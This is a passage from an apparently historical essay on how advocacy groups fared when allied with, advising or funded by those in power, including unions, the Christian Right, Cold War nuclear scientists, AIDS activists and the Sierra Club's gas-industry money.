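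The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers and many other workers, went further. In 2022 the Biden administration provided about $36 billion to rescue a pension fund covering about 350,000 Teamster workers and retirees. The union's president, Sean O'Brien, nevertheless spoke at the Republican convention in July 2024, and in September the union declined to endorse a presidential candidate for the first time since 1996. In a survey the union published, about 60% of members preferred Donald Trump and 34% preferred Kamala Harris. Many regional Teamster bodies endorsed Harris anyway. The firefighters' union also made no endorsement, while most other large unions backed Harris.

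O'Brien got some return for staying neutral. Trump chose Lori Chavez-DeRemer as labour secretary. O'Brien had recommended her, and she was one of the few Republicans in Congress to have sponsored the unions' main reform bill. But in January 2025 Trump fired a member of the labour board, leaving it without enough members to decide cases for most of the year. In March he ordered an end to collective bargaining across much of the federal government. In December the House voted 231 to 195 to reverse that order, with 20 Republicans joining the Democrats. Some Republicans will therefore sometimes vote with unions, but too few to make a general switch of allegiance attractive.

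### The Christian Right and *Roe v. Wade*

Conservative Christians formed a similar alliance with the Republicans in the late 1970s. In August 1980 Reagan told 15,000 evangelicals in Dallas that he knew they could not endorse him, but "I want you to know that I endorse you." Their churches and broadcasters could reach voters the party had not yet won. Schlozman notes that Republicans in 1970s surveys favoured fewer restrictions on abortion than Democrats did, so the movement helped change the party's position as well as its membership.

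For a long time it got little in return on abortion. Reagan's party put economic conservatives first, and in 1992 three Supreme Court justices appointed by Reagan and George H. W. Bush helped preserve *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that protected a right to abortion. Activists became stricter about appointments. In 2005 conservatives forced George W. Bush to withdraw a nominee they did not trust, and in 2016 Trump published a list of possible justices to reassure them. Trump appointed three justices, who all voted to overturn *Roe* in June 2022.

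Frymer included the Christian Right among possible captured groups in 1999, but its victory over *Roe* shows that such a group can still get what it most wants. Schlozman attributes the long campaign against *Roe* to the movement's place inside the Republican Party. The movement's main demand was also easier to meet than labour's. After Republicans ended the filibuster for Supreme Court nominees in 2017, a president and a bare majority of senators could change the Court, whereas a new labour law still needs 60 Senate votes.

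Abortion then became a liability for Republicans, as voters in several states, including conservative Kansas, sided with abortion rights. The party's 2024 platform dropped its long-standing call for national limits on abortion. Leading anti-abortion groups objected to Trump's position but supported him against Harris.

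## American scientists and nuclear weapons policy, 1945–1963

The scientists who built the atomic bomb were too few to swing an election, but in 1945 they understood the weapon far better than the politicians who had to decide what to do with it. Some of them spent the next eighteen years trying to restrain the government's nuclear policy, often while receiving government research funding and access to secret information. They helped win a civilian atomic agency in 1946 and a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Over the same years, the American stockpile grew from a few bombs to about 28,000.

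### The fight over the May-Johnson bill

Lawyers for the Army, which had run the wartime Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb, helped draft the May-Johnson bill to govern atomic energy in peacetime. The bill, which President Truman backed in October 1945, proposed a part-time commission that could include serving military officers and would have sweeping powers over research. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the bill acceptable, as did Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. Many scientists at the project's sites in Chicago and Oak Ridge, Tennessee, found it unacceptable, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

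In November the objectors formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, later the Federation of American Scientists, and began lobbying Congress. Their only leverage was that they could withhold their labour. The Nuclear Museum quotes Fermi as saying that scientists were not unwilling to work for the government but unable to, a warning that the laboratories might lose their staff. Some were already leaving. Truman dropped the bill before the end of the month, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a new one that put civilians in charge.

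The McMahon Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ownership of the bombs and the factories that made them. But Congress had added a Military Liaison Committee to advise the commissioners, required the head of the weapons division to be a military officer, and let the president transfer bombs to the armed forces. A spy scandal in February 1946 had also led Congress to replace the bill's section on sharing information with one on controlling it. Anyone who wanted access to secret atomic data now needed an FBI investigation of their "character, associations, and loyalty".

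The scientists had won civilian control, but the military was still the new agency's main customer. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, Louis Ridenour, a physicist who had campaigned for the Act, complained to the AEC's chairman in 1948 that the agency was reluctant to do anything that conservatives in Congress or the armed forces might dislike. By then, many scientists' larger hope, international control of atomic energy, had failed. The threat to stop work had also lost its force, because enough scientists stayed at the weapons laboratories to build the arsenal without the others.

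### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer became the government's leading scientific adviser. In 1949 he chaired the AEC committee that advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, which it called a potential "weapon of genocide". He recommended making more atomic bombs instead. Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb anyway.

Oppenheimer had supported left-wing causes in the 1930s, and he admitted inventing parts of what he told wartime security officers about an espionage attempt. The government had known most of this for years. In December 1953 it suspended his security clearance, and he asked for a hearing. Edward Teller, the physicist who had pressed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, testified that he would prefer to see the country's interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". On 29 June 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission ruled against Oppenheimer by four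 votes to one, citing his character and associations.

The AEC revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance one day before his consulting contract expired, though it could have ended his access by letting the contract lapse. Spite partly explains the decision, since Oppenheimer had once ridiculed Lewis Strauss in front of Congress, and Strauss was now the AEC's chairman. Rubinson argues in *Redefining Science* (2016) that the decision was also an ultimatum to other scientists about what kind of advice they could give.

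Oppenheimer kept his job running a research institute in Princeton, so the ruling affected his access more than his income. Without a clearance he could not read the reports officials were debating or attend their meetings. If he criticised a weapon in public, its supporters could reply that he had not seen the latest evidence, and he had no way to check it. An adviser who wanted to stay useful therefore had a reason to choose his arguments carefully, even if nobody had threatened him.

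Few scientists broke with the government over the 1954 Oppenheimer security case, though some people had expected them to. That year James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led more than forty scientists and engineers in a secret study for President Eisenhower on the danger of surprise attack. Edward Teller, whose side had won the case, permanently lost many of his friends in physics.

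### Pauling and the petition

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a fifteen-megaton hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and all 23 men aboard became ill. Scientists outside the government could study fallout without access to government secrets. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds, calculated that the Americans had greatly understated the radioactivity their tests released, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*.

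Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at the California Institute of Technology, asked other American scientists in 1957 to sign an appeal for an end to nuclear testing. He received two thousand favourable replies within ten days. The National Library of Medicine reports that President Eisenhower complained of "scientists that seem to be out of their own field of competence". In January 1958 Pauling took a wider petition with 9,235 signatures to the United Nations, and the number later passed 11,000.

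Pauling organised the petition himself and needed no clearance, so the government had little to take away from him, though it could still make the work unpleasant. He gave up the chairmanship of Caltech's chemistry division under pressure in 1958 but remained a professor. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of the people who had helped him collect signatures, and he refused. In March 1961 the subcommittee accused him of "consistent pro-Soviet bias", as The Press' *Pro-Soviet Bias* (1961) reported.

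Time made two fairer criticisms. The petition did not mention inspection, and Pauling stated as certain that testing would harm future children when the genetic evidence was still unsettled. He was closer to the truth about the general danger than his critics allowed. The National Security Archive cites a 2001 government study that tentatively concluded that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

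Pauling was free to speak his mind but lacked Teller's access to the president. Three weeks after Pauling published his appeal, Teller and Lawrence told Eisenhower that further tests would produce a hydrogen bomb with very little fallout. Two days later, Eisenhower predicted "an absolutely clean bomb" at a news conference, according to the notes for chapter nineteen of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*.

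### The scientists in the White House

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. In response, Eisenhower created the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) and put Killian in charge. Most of its members were university physicists who had worked on the bomb or on radar during the war. They included Hans Bethe, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb and then helped build it.

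Until then Eisenhower had heard about testing mainly from Strauss and Teller, who gave him the impression that scientists agreed with them. In the spring of 1958 PSAC told him that a test ban could be monitored and would serve American security. The National Academies note that the Defense Department and the AEC had taken the opposite position. That autumn the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated, and neither superpower tested again for almost three years. Because the president changed his policy partly on PSAC's advice, the committee had more than the appearance of power that Selznick saw in formal co-optation.

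The committee also asked for and got more federal money for science. Its members kept their university posts, but their universities were coming to depend on government research contracts. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, accepts that the members and their institutions gained financially, but thinks their concern about the arms race was real.

### Earthquakes and hidden bombs

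Explosions in the atmosphere are easy to detect from a distance, but underground explosions are harder because they shake the ground much as small earthquakes do. In the summer of 1958, scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva and agreed that about 170 stations on land could pick up underground explosions as small as five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors that the stations could not identify.

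The agreement soon broke down. American tests that October produced weaker signals than scientists had expected, so many more earthquakes would look like possible bombs. In March 1959 researchers at RAND, which worked mainly for the Air Force, published a way to hide a test by exploding the bomb in a very large cavity. In theory this would weaken the signal by a factor of about 300, making a 30-kiloton bomb look like one of 0.1 kilotons. Bethe, who wanted a ban, found that the theory was sound and had to explain it to Soviet scientists in Geneva. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) describes how the two delegations divided along national lines over the instruments, theories and data.

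Americans who agreed about the seismic data still disagreed about how many inspections a test ban needed. Glenn Seaborg, Kennedy's AEC chairman, wanted the number to rise with the number of earthquakes. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought that a few would be enough to deter cheating and that one secret test would not matter anyway. If inspectors could visit 20 of 100 suspicious tremors a year, a government that tested once would have a one in five chance of a visit to the site, while one that tested five times would have about a two in three chance of at least one visit. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm five secret tests could do, which can't be determined from seismic data.

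In March 1961 a panel under the physicist James Fisk told Kennedy that seismic signals alone could not yet distinguish an underground nuclear explosion from an earthquake, and that even the largest-scale Soviet cheating might weaken the American deterrent but would not destroy it. A week later RAND argued in a report that cheating mattered a great deal. A member of Fisk's panel had co-written the report, and Teller had vouched for its technical accuracy. In July another PSAC panel reported that the United States had no urgent need to test. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, rejected the panel's findings, and a puzzled Kennedy asked who had written their analysis.

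Kennedy decided in August 1961 to resume testing. Before he could announce it, the Soviet Union said that it would test first, and his administration condemned the Soviet decision as a blow to peace. Edward R. Murrow, who ran the government's overseas information service, suggested using the delay before American tests to blame Moscow for the health risks of fallout. He thought this might also "pretty well destroy the Ban the Bomb movement in Britain". PSAC's advice had failed to prevent Kennedy's decision, and the government was ready to use the outsiders' best argument, the danger of fallout, against them.

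### What the treaty stopped

In August 1962 the Americans and British offered two draft treaties, one banning all nuclear tests and the other banning all but underground tests. The argument over the first narrowed to how many inspections to allow on Soviet soil each year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three, and the Americans came down to seven. In July 1963 the three governments settled for a partial ban, which needed no inspections, and they signed it in Moscow on 5 August. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, call it the first major formal arms control agreement between the two sides in the Cold War.

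Teller testified against the treaty in the Senate. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory that Teller had helped to found, supported it and said that most scientists agreed with him. The Joint Chiefs supported it on conditions that included a vigorous programme of underground tests. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

| Country | Tests above ground or under water | Last of these | Tests underground |
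|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 1962 | 815 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 1962 | 496 |
| Britain | 21 | 1958 | 24 |
| France | 50 | 1974 | 160 |
| China | 23 | 1980 | 22 |

France and China did not sign, but they tested in the atmosphere much less than the superpowers had. The average radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963 and then fell steeply. The arms race continued with underground tests, about 700 by the United States and nearly 500 by the Soviet Union. In the five years after the treaty, the United States averaged more than 40 tests a year, far more than in the 1950s. Later treaties limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States stopped testing in 1992 and signed a complete ban in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 after a debate that was again partly about verification, as the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive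 Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* explains.

### Whether the advisers gave up too much

Rubinson argues that scientists kept their influence after 1954 by accepting nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. They dropped the claim that nuclear weapons were immoral and argued for a test ban on technical grounds. This let Teller reply with technical objections, and once the experts publicly disagreed, politicians could choose the advice they preferred. Rubinson thinks Pauling's moral case was stronger.

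Bridger disputes much of this. Thousands of scientists signed petitions for a ban and no organised group of them opposed it, so Teller did not represent half of a divided profession. She also points out that Pauling's argument worked only against tests that produced fallout. A moral case against underground testing amounted to a case for disarmament, and pressing it without regard to Soviet cheating could have meant the United States disarming unilaterally. Few PSAC members supported that, whatever they feared from a hearing.

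Bridger seems right about the limits of the fallout argument, since the treaty banned the tests that Pauling's supporters most feared but allowed nearly all the others. The clean bomb also shows that supporters of testing could find a technical answer to a moral complaint. But Rubinson has a point that Teller didn't need half the profession behind him, because a president or senator who wanted to keep testing needed only one or two eminent physicists to say that the Soviet Union could cheat.

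The historian Benjamin Wilson makes the harsher charge, in the Harvard Gazette interview *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), that the leading advisers represented weapons contractors and other military institutions and always argued for more research to make better weapons. The record of the President's Science Advisory Committee only partly supports this. The committee called for the cancellation of the Jupiter missile and opposed large-scale production of the Nike Zeus antimissile system. But it backed the Polaris submarine missile and was willing to support an experimental antimissile system, which is close to what Wilson calls "development without deployment". Advisers who believed in deterrence would have favoured submarines anyway, because an enemy could not easily destroy them in a first strike, and their contracts gave them little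 reason to reconsider.

The best defence of the advisers is that outsiders alone might not have ended atmospheric testing. Pauling had made fallout a political problem, but Eisenhower did not take his advice. Somebody had to persuade the president that a ban was safe, and PSAC did so in 1958. Its part in the final treaty is harder to establish. Eisenhower had offered Khrushchev a ban on atmospheric tests alone in 1959, and even the RAND report of 1961 accepted a partial ban, covering atmospheric tests, some tests in space and the larger underground ones. The main change by 1963 was that Khrushchev would accept a partial ban, for reasons that had more to do with the Cuban missile crisis and his quarrel with China than with American physicists. The insiders deserve more credit for the testing pause that began in 1958 than for the treaty, and they did not get the complete ban they wanted most.

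Their access also lasted only as long as presidents found it useful. After several science advisers publicly opposed Richard Nixon's plans for an antimissile system and a supersonic airliner, he abolished the committee.

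## AIDS activists and the US health agencies, 1987–1996

AIDS activists won seats on federal research committees in 1990, while they could still gather a thousand people to protest outside an agency. The scientists who advised Eisenhower and Kennedy, by contrast, had relied on access alone. The activists helped change how the United States tests and approves drugs, but their best-known organisation split after a dispute over whether its members should meet officials at all.

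AIDS is the late stage of infection with HIV, a virus that destroys the immune cells the body needs to fight other infections. US cases rose from about 9,000 in 1985 to more than 400,000 in 1994, and most of the early patients were gay men. In March 1987 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug, approved AZT, the first treatment for HIV. AZT was toxic, and activists soon began protesting the price its maker, Burroughs Wellcome, charged.

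The same month, the playwright Larry Kramer and others in New York founded the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP). In *Impure Science*, a sociological history of AIDS research, Epstein (1996) reports that by the end of 1988 the New York chapter had a budget of $300,000 and more than 150 people at its weekly meetings. The money came from supporters' donations and purchases of T-shirts and posters, so no agency or company could cut it off.

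### Why researchers needed patients

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for most public research on AIDS drugs. One of its branches, headed by the immunologist Anthony Fauci, ran the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, a network of university researchers who tested drugs on patients. Researchers first ran a small trial to check whether a drug was safe. In later trials, they randomly assigned patients to the new drug or an alternative, often a placebo, and compared the results. Testing could take years, and many people with AIDS did not expect to live that long.

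ACT UP wanted the FDA to release drugs after the first safety tests, and it wanted the NIH to test more drugs in trials that sick people could bear to join. Ellen Cooper, who headed the FDA's antiviral division, objected that if patients could easily get unproven drugs, few would volunteer for trials, and nobody would learn which drugs worked.

Martin Delaney, who ran a San Francisco treatment group called Project Inform, reversed this argument in 1988. He said that because a trial was often the only way to get a drug, patients were cheating to get in, sharing pills to reduce the risk of getting only a placebo, and dropping out if they learned they were taking one.

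When patients break a trial's rules, the trial could fail to show that a drug works. Suppose 100 patients get a drug that cuts the chance of serious illness from 40% to 20%, and another 100 get a placebo. If everyone follows the rules, about 20 people in the drug group and 40 in the placebo group fall ill. Now suppose half the placebo group secretly obtains the drug and a quarter of the drug group stops taking it. About 25 people in the drug group and 30 in the placebo group would then fall ill. That difference could easily be due to chance, so researchers might abandon a drug that halves the risk.

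Patients could therefore ruin a trial without organising anything. Researchers badly needed activists who could persuade patients to enrol and follow the rules. The researchers also had to believe that these activists spoke for patients, which was only partly true. Michelle Roland, a San Francisco activist, later said that she had represented activists and never people with AIDS in general.

Patients could sometimes do without the NIH. In May 1987 activists asked Fauci to recommend pentamidine, which seemed to prevent the pneumonia that killed many people with AIDS. He refused because there was too little evidence. Community doctors and patients in New York and San Francisco ran their own trials, and in 1989 the FDA approved an inhaled form of the drug based on their results. This was the first time the agency had approved a drug using only data from community research.

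### Learning the science

Most of the activists who dealt with researchers had no scientific training. Mark Harrington, who became a leader of ACT UP's Treatment and Data Committee in New York, had studied German critical theory and was writing film scripts. He stayed up one night listing the words he did not understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Iris Long, a pharmaceutical chemist in ACT UP, taught newcomers. In San Francisco, Brenda Lein took home a stack of papers about one drug and read them about ten times before they made sense.

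Learning the science let activists ask specific questions, such as why a trial excluded people with a particular blood test result. An official has to answer such a question, but can dismiss a demand for a cure as impossible. Activists discovered that researchers at one New York site had screened 150 people for trials of the drug ddI and found only three who met the entry rules.

Activists also found allies among the government's own statisticians. Susan Ellenberg, the chief statistician for the NIH's AIDS trials, picked up ACT UP's research agenda at a conference in Montreal in 1989, and later invited activists to join her working group. Researchers had been excluding patients who took other medicines, to keep their data "clean". David Byar, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, explained that this was usually unnecessary. Random assignment tends to spread these patients evenly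 between the groups, so they do not bias the comparison. Cancer researchers already included them. Activists could therefore win this point by taking one side in an existing argument among experts, without having to overturn medical science.

### From protest to a seat on the committee

The FDA made its first concessions before the largest protests. In July 1988 its commissioner, Frank Young, told a hostile audience in Boston that patients could import small amounts of unapproved AIDS drugs for their own use. ACT UP went ahead with its planned protest anyway. On 11 October more than a thousand people surrounded the agency's headquarters in Maryland, some lying under cardboard tombstones, and police arrested about 200 of them.

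Activists met FDA officials two weeks after the demonstration. They had published some forty demands but chose about five to discuss. David Barr, a lawyer in the group, called the demonstration "theater" and thought it had worked because the activists could show their strength in protests and their knowledge in meetings. The protests may also have made the requests seem more moderate, a radical flank effect, although many of the same people both protested and negotiated.

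Jim Eigo and other members of the New York committee then developed the "parallel track", which would give a drug free to people who could not join a trial. They would get it once it had passed its first safety tests, while the trials continued. Fauci endorsed the idea in June 1989, saying that researchers could enrol patients without needing "to hold a gun to their heads". Bristol-Myers soon began supplying ddI through the parallel track. Cooper's fear proved exaggerated, since researchers still completed their trials.

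The NIH was a harder target because its failings were harder to explain. Harrington argued that the trials network spent most of its money on AZT and similar drugs because the researchers who studied them ran its committees. Late in 1989 activists forced their way into one of the network's meetings. Officials offered them an advisory group with no say in what the network studied, which would have been co-optation in the narrow sense. The activists turned it down and asked for seats on the network's committees.

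On 21 May 1990 a thousand demonstrators came to the NIH campus, where police arrested 82. Peter Staley, a New York activist, had suggested warning Fauci over dinner so that the protest would not damage their working relationship. Fauci eventually opened all the network's meetings and put 22 community representatives on its committees, including the executive committee. In return, he wanted the activists to tone down their rhetoric.

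| What ACT UP asked for in 1988 | What had changed by the mid-1990s |
|---|---|
| Access to drugs that had passed the first safety tests | Companies supplied ddI, ddC and d4T to patients outside trials |
| An end to placebo trials | Researchers still used placebos, and most treatment activists accepted them where doctors had no effective treatment |
| Freedom to take other medicines during a trial | Many more trials allowed it |
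| Trials open to every affected group | White patients fell from 82% of new recruits in 1988 to 56% in 1994, and the ratio of men to women fell from about 13 to 1 to about 5 to 1 |

The FDA also began approving drugs based on a surrogate marker, a measurement that researchers hope will predict whether patients live longer. For AIDS it used the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. A trial can detect a rise in CD4 cells within months, without waiting for people to die. Under the FDA's accelerated approval policy, a company could sell its drug on this evidence if it agreed to run further trials.

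### The proposed moratorium and the split

After some activists gained seats, others questioned the purpose of having them. Women in ACT UP had struggled to get any attention from the same officials. The government's definition of AIDS left out conditions that only women developed, so many sick women could not claim disability benefits. Officials said they lacked the data to change the definition, but researchers had excluded most women of childbearing age from the trials that might have provided it. The women had to stage a sit-in at the office of the head of the trials network to get a meeting with him.

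In December 1990, women in ACT UP finally got a national conference on women and HIV. As it ended, three of them were in the hotel lobby when they met members of the Treatment and Data Committee who were on their way to a social event with the officials the women had been fighting. Women in the New York chapter then proposed a six-month moratorium on face-to-face meetings with government officials. Harrington was incredulous that some members wanted to give up access that ACT UP had demanded for years.

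A six-month moratorium on meetings with officials might have put pressure on the NIH, which had come to rely on activists' advice. The women's group felt ignored, so it had little access to lose and could gain a good deal from the plan. But the activists who would have had to stop meeting officials did not feel ignored, and many of them had HIV and could not count on having six months to spare.

The women were also still winning concessions from outside the agencies. The government later broadened its definition of AIDS, and in 1993 the FDA began to insist that companies include women in nearly all new drug trials. Some of the women were wrong about at least one trial, of AZT in pregnant women, which they had denounced as unethical because it seemed to put fetuses ahead of the women. In 1994 the trial showed that the drug cut the share of babies born with HIV from more than a quarter to 8%.

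Members of ACT UP's Treatment and Data Committee left on 22 January 1992 to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG), according to TAG's *TAG at Ten*. About a dozen people left, and TAG's *Annals of Crisis* attributes the split to infighting at a time when many of ACT UP's leaders were ill or dying. ACT UP had already split in San Francisco in 1990, where a group of mostly white men with HIV wanted to concentrate on drugs, while many of the women and members of colour also wanted to confront racism, sexism and unequal health care.

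When TAG split from ACT UP, ACT UP lost many of its scientific experts and TAG could no longer easily gather a crowd for protests. The experts became less accountable to other activists, and newcomers struggled to follow their work. One TAG member described the training as "sink or swim". The movement shrank partly because of the split, but also because its leaders kept dying and the drugs they had fought for were disappointing.

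### Who paid the Treatment Action Group

Drug companies gave TAG money. Epstein reports that it accepted small donations from Burroughs Wellcome and arranged a $1 million grant from the company to the American Foundation for AIDS Research, a charity, for community-run trials. In February 1992 ACT UP's members had debated whether Staley was colluding with the industry by asking it to fund such trials, and he said he would take money from the devil to save his friends' lives.

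Epstein gives no figure for Burroughs Wellcome's donations to TAG, so TAG's behaviour is better evidence of how far it depended on the company. Five days after TAG was founded, eight of its members chained themselves to trucks at another drug company, Astra, over the price of a drug for an eye infection. In 1993 TAG publicly attacked the evidence for combining AZT with ddC, although Burroughs Wellcome made AZT.

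TAG also attacked the NIH, publishing a long critique in July 1992 of how the agency spent its $800 million AIDS budget. Senator Edward Kennedy used the report as the basis for legislation that strengthened a central office to oversee the agency's AIDS work. An organisation under the NIH's direction would probably not have asked Congress to reorganise the agency.

### Persuaded or absorbed

TAG's members changed their minds on some important questions. In 1988 ACT UP had called it unethical to give a placebo to anyone seriously ill, but by 1991 Eigo accepted placebos in short trials that could quickly settle an important question. The obvious alternative, comparing patients on a new drug with earlier untreated patients, could make a useless drug look effective, because doctors were getting better at treating AIDS and the newer patients would probably live longer anyway.

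An institution absorbs activists when they change their aims to keep something it controls, such as a job, a grant or a seat. This differs from persuasion, in which activists change their minds because of evidence or an argument that would have convinced them whoever presented it. The two can be hard to tell apart because the institution may also decide which evidence activists see. The Treatment Action Group's (TAG's) later doubts about accelerated approval are a good test of the distinction, because activists had helped to win that policy.

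In April 1993 the Concorde trial, run by British and French researchers, reported on 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms. Those who started AZT at once had higher CD4 counts than those who waited, but were no more likely to be alive after three years (92% against 93%). Two months later, an American trial found that patients taking both AZT and ddC did no better overall than those taking either drug alone. Barr shouted at the lead researcher, "I have staked my life." The FDA had approved the combination because it raised CD4 counts.

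In 1994 TAG argued that accelerated approval was encouraging companies to produce more drugs as mediocre as AZT, and that some companies were avoiding the follow-up trials they had promised. It did not ask the FDA to end the policy, but it opposed early approval based on one 24-week study for saquinavir, a new kind of drug from Hoffmann-La Roche. TAG wanted trials with as many as 5,000 patients, and a separate programme to supply the drug to people who needed it in the meantime.

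The timing suggests that the bad results persuaded TAG's members. They had held their seats for about four years before they raised these doubts, but the results were only about a year old. Their new position also put them at odds with Hoffmann-La Roche and with the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, who wanted to keep accelerated approval. Burroughs Wellcome might have welcomed slower approval for its competitors, but TAG was also criticising the evidence for the company's own drug.

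Activists in San Francisco had seen the same Concorde trial results as the Treatment Action Group (TAG) and still defended fast approval. Some of them also sat on NIH committees, and Project Inform, a San Francisco group, had taken $150,000 from Burroughs Wellcome, the maker of AZT. So neither the evidence, access to the NIH, nor company money can by itself explain why TAG changed its mind. The San Francisco groups had reasonable objections to Concorde. Patients in the trial had taken twice the dose that later became standard, and 282 of the 872 people assigned to wait had started AZT before they became ill, which could have hidden a benefit of early treatment.

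Lein thought the two sides disagreed because she answered telephone calls from people who wanted drugs immediately, while members of the Treatment Action Group (TAG) did not. G'dali Braverman, another San Francisco activist, thought that activists who learned enough science could begin to think like scientists and lose sight of patients. TAG could reply that most of its activists had HIV themselves, as *A Word About TAG* points out. But Braverman's explanation fits some of what happened, because TAG's members had learned about trials partly from government statisticians and had come to share many of their standards.

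Epstein (1995), in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, found "little or no evidence" that activists who worked inside the system had been co-opted in any fundamental sense. He was openly sympathetic to the movement, but on drug approval he seems right. His conclusion is weaker for the subjects that activists stopped discussing. Jason Heyman, who wanted the community representatives to consider alternative treatments, said a prominent activist told him to leave the room. No trial result had settled whether alternative treatments deserved discussion. Garance Franke-Ruta, who joined ACT UP at 17 and later belonged to TAG, said that as activists learned what was possible, "the less we were able to ask for".

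The FDA approved saquinavir in December 1995. TAG was right that the company had not studied it well enough, since the body absorbed only about 4% of each dose of the original version. But related drugs approved early the next year were much stronger. In a trial of one, ritonavir, among 1,090 people with advanced AIDS, 4.8% of those taking the drug died, compared with 8.4% of those on a placebo. Doctors began combining these drugs with older ones, and the US death rate from HIV fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997.

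The ritonavir trial supports TAG's view that researchers could measure deaths without waiting for years. TAG's plan to supply drugs to patients during longer trials would have been harder to carry out, because manufacturers could not yet make enough of the drugs. In the summer of 1995, 18,500 people entered lotteries for about 3,600 places in the manufacturers' early-access programmes.

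## US environmental groups, company money and party alignment

The Treatment Action Group took small gifts from a drug company while attacking the evidence for that company's drug. Two of the largest American environmental groups had much bigger dealings with business and took opposite approaches to accepting its money. The Sierra Club, a membership organisation founded in 1892, secretly accepted about $26 million linked to a gas producer. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), which scientists founded in 1967 to fight the pesticide DDT, advised companies but refused money from those it worked with. Over the same decades, the environmental movement lost most of its Republican support.

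### The Sierra Club and Chesapeake Energy

In 2002 the Sierra Club began its Beyond Coal campaign to stop companies from building coal-fired power stations. Gas producers stood to benefit, because utilities that could not burn coal would often burn gas. In 2007 the Club started taking money from people and subsidiaries connected with Chesapeake Energy, one of the country's largest gas companies. Most of the money came from Chesapeake's chief executive, Aubrey McClendon, and the Club kept the source secret, according to TIME's *How the Sierra Club Took Millions From the Natural Gas Industry*.

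Early in 2008 Carl Pope, who ran the Club until 2010, told a trade magazine that gas was the best of the fossil fuels, though renewable energy was better. In 2009 he joined McClendon on trips to promote gas over coal, while McClendon's money was still reaching the Club anonymously. Many environmentalists shared Pope's opinion. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then an environmental lawyer, argued in 2009 for a quick switch from coal to gas.

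Local members were less keen on gas. Companies were fracking in new areas, pumping water and chemicals underground to crack the rock and release gas. People in Pennsylvania and New York feared for their drinking water, and gas's climate advantage over coal did not reassure them.

Michael Brune, who had led the more confrontational Rainforest Action Network, became the Club's executive director in March 2010. He says he learned about the money soon afterwards. In August he asked the board to stop accepting it and to turn down another $30 million that Chesapeake had promised verbally. Brune said the $30 million was worth a quarter of the Club's annual budget. The board agreed to both requests, and the Club had to cut staff. It also stopped taking gifts from any fossil fuel company or executive. Chesapeake says the two sides ended the arrangement together, which Brune denies.

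The Club's members found out a year and a half later, and only after reporters had started asking. In late January 2012, two activists in West Virginia asked Brune whether the Club had taken money from Chesapeake. He replied, "We do not and will not take any money" from gas companies, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Sierra Club Tells Members We Don't Take Money from Chesapeake Energy* (2012). His reply was accurate about the present but didn't address whether the Club had taken money in the past. Brune gave his account to TIME the same week.

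It is harder to say whether the money changed what the Club said about gas. In Sierra Club's *Clean Energy*, Brune writes that the board had concluded from the best science of the time that gas might be a necessary step towards clean energy, and that the first gifts arrived in the same period. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but later events give his account some support. In September 2010, after the board had refused the money, its chairman still called gas a "flawed but necessary transition fuel". CounterPunch's *The Sierra Club Took Millions From Fracking Industry* (2012) reports that Lisa Wright, an executive committee member of a chapter in upstate New York, left the Club in May 2011 because it wanted to regulate fracking instead of banning it. By February 2012 Brune was saying that the country should "leapfrog over gas whenever possible". If the policy had depended on the gifts,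 it would probably have changed faster once they stopped.

The gifts may still have affected how forcefully the Club spoke. Without them, Pope might have made fewer trips with McClendon, and the national office might have listened to its chapters sooner. No public document settles this, and members could not judge it because they did not know about the gifts. The Club's failure to tell them seems a more serious charge than the accusation that it sold its opinion.

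McClendon paid to expand a campaign the Club had already chosen, so he did not need to change anyone's mind. This makes the case closer to channeling than to movement capture. He told Chesapeake's shareholders in 2012 that he had no regrets, because gas was competing with coal for market share, the campaign had stopped 150 coal plants, and the demand those plants would have met would go to gas. The money gave the Club a much larger campaign against coal, which helped Chesapeake by weakening a competitor. The Club could withhold its good name, which was valuable to a gas company that wanted to look green, and it did so in 2010 at considerable cost. Its campaign survived, partly because Michael Bloomberg, the mayor of New York, openly gave it $50 million the next year.

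### The Environmental Defense Fund and McDonald's

In 1987 the Citizens' Clearinghouse for Hazardous Waste, a network of local groups led by Lois Gibbs, began a national campaign against the polystyrene foam boxes McDonald's used for its hamburgers. Schoolchildren mailed used boxes back to the company, and some local governments voted to ban foam packaging. McDonald's defended the foam and tried to recycle it.

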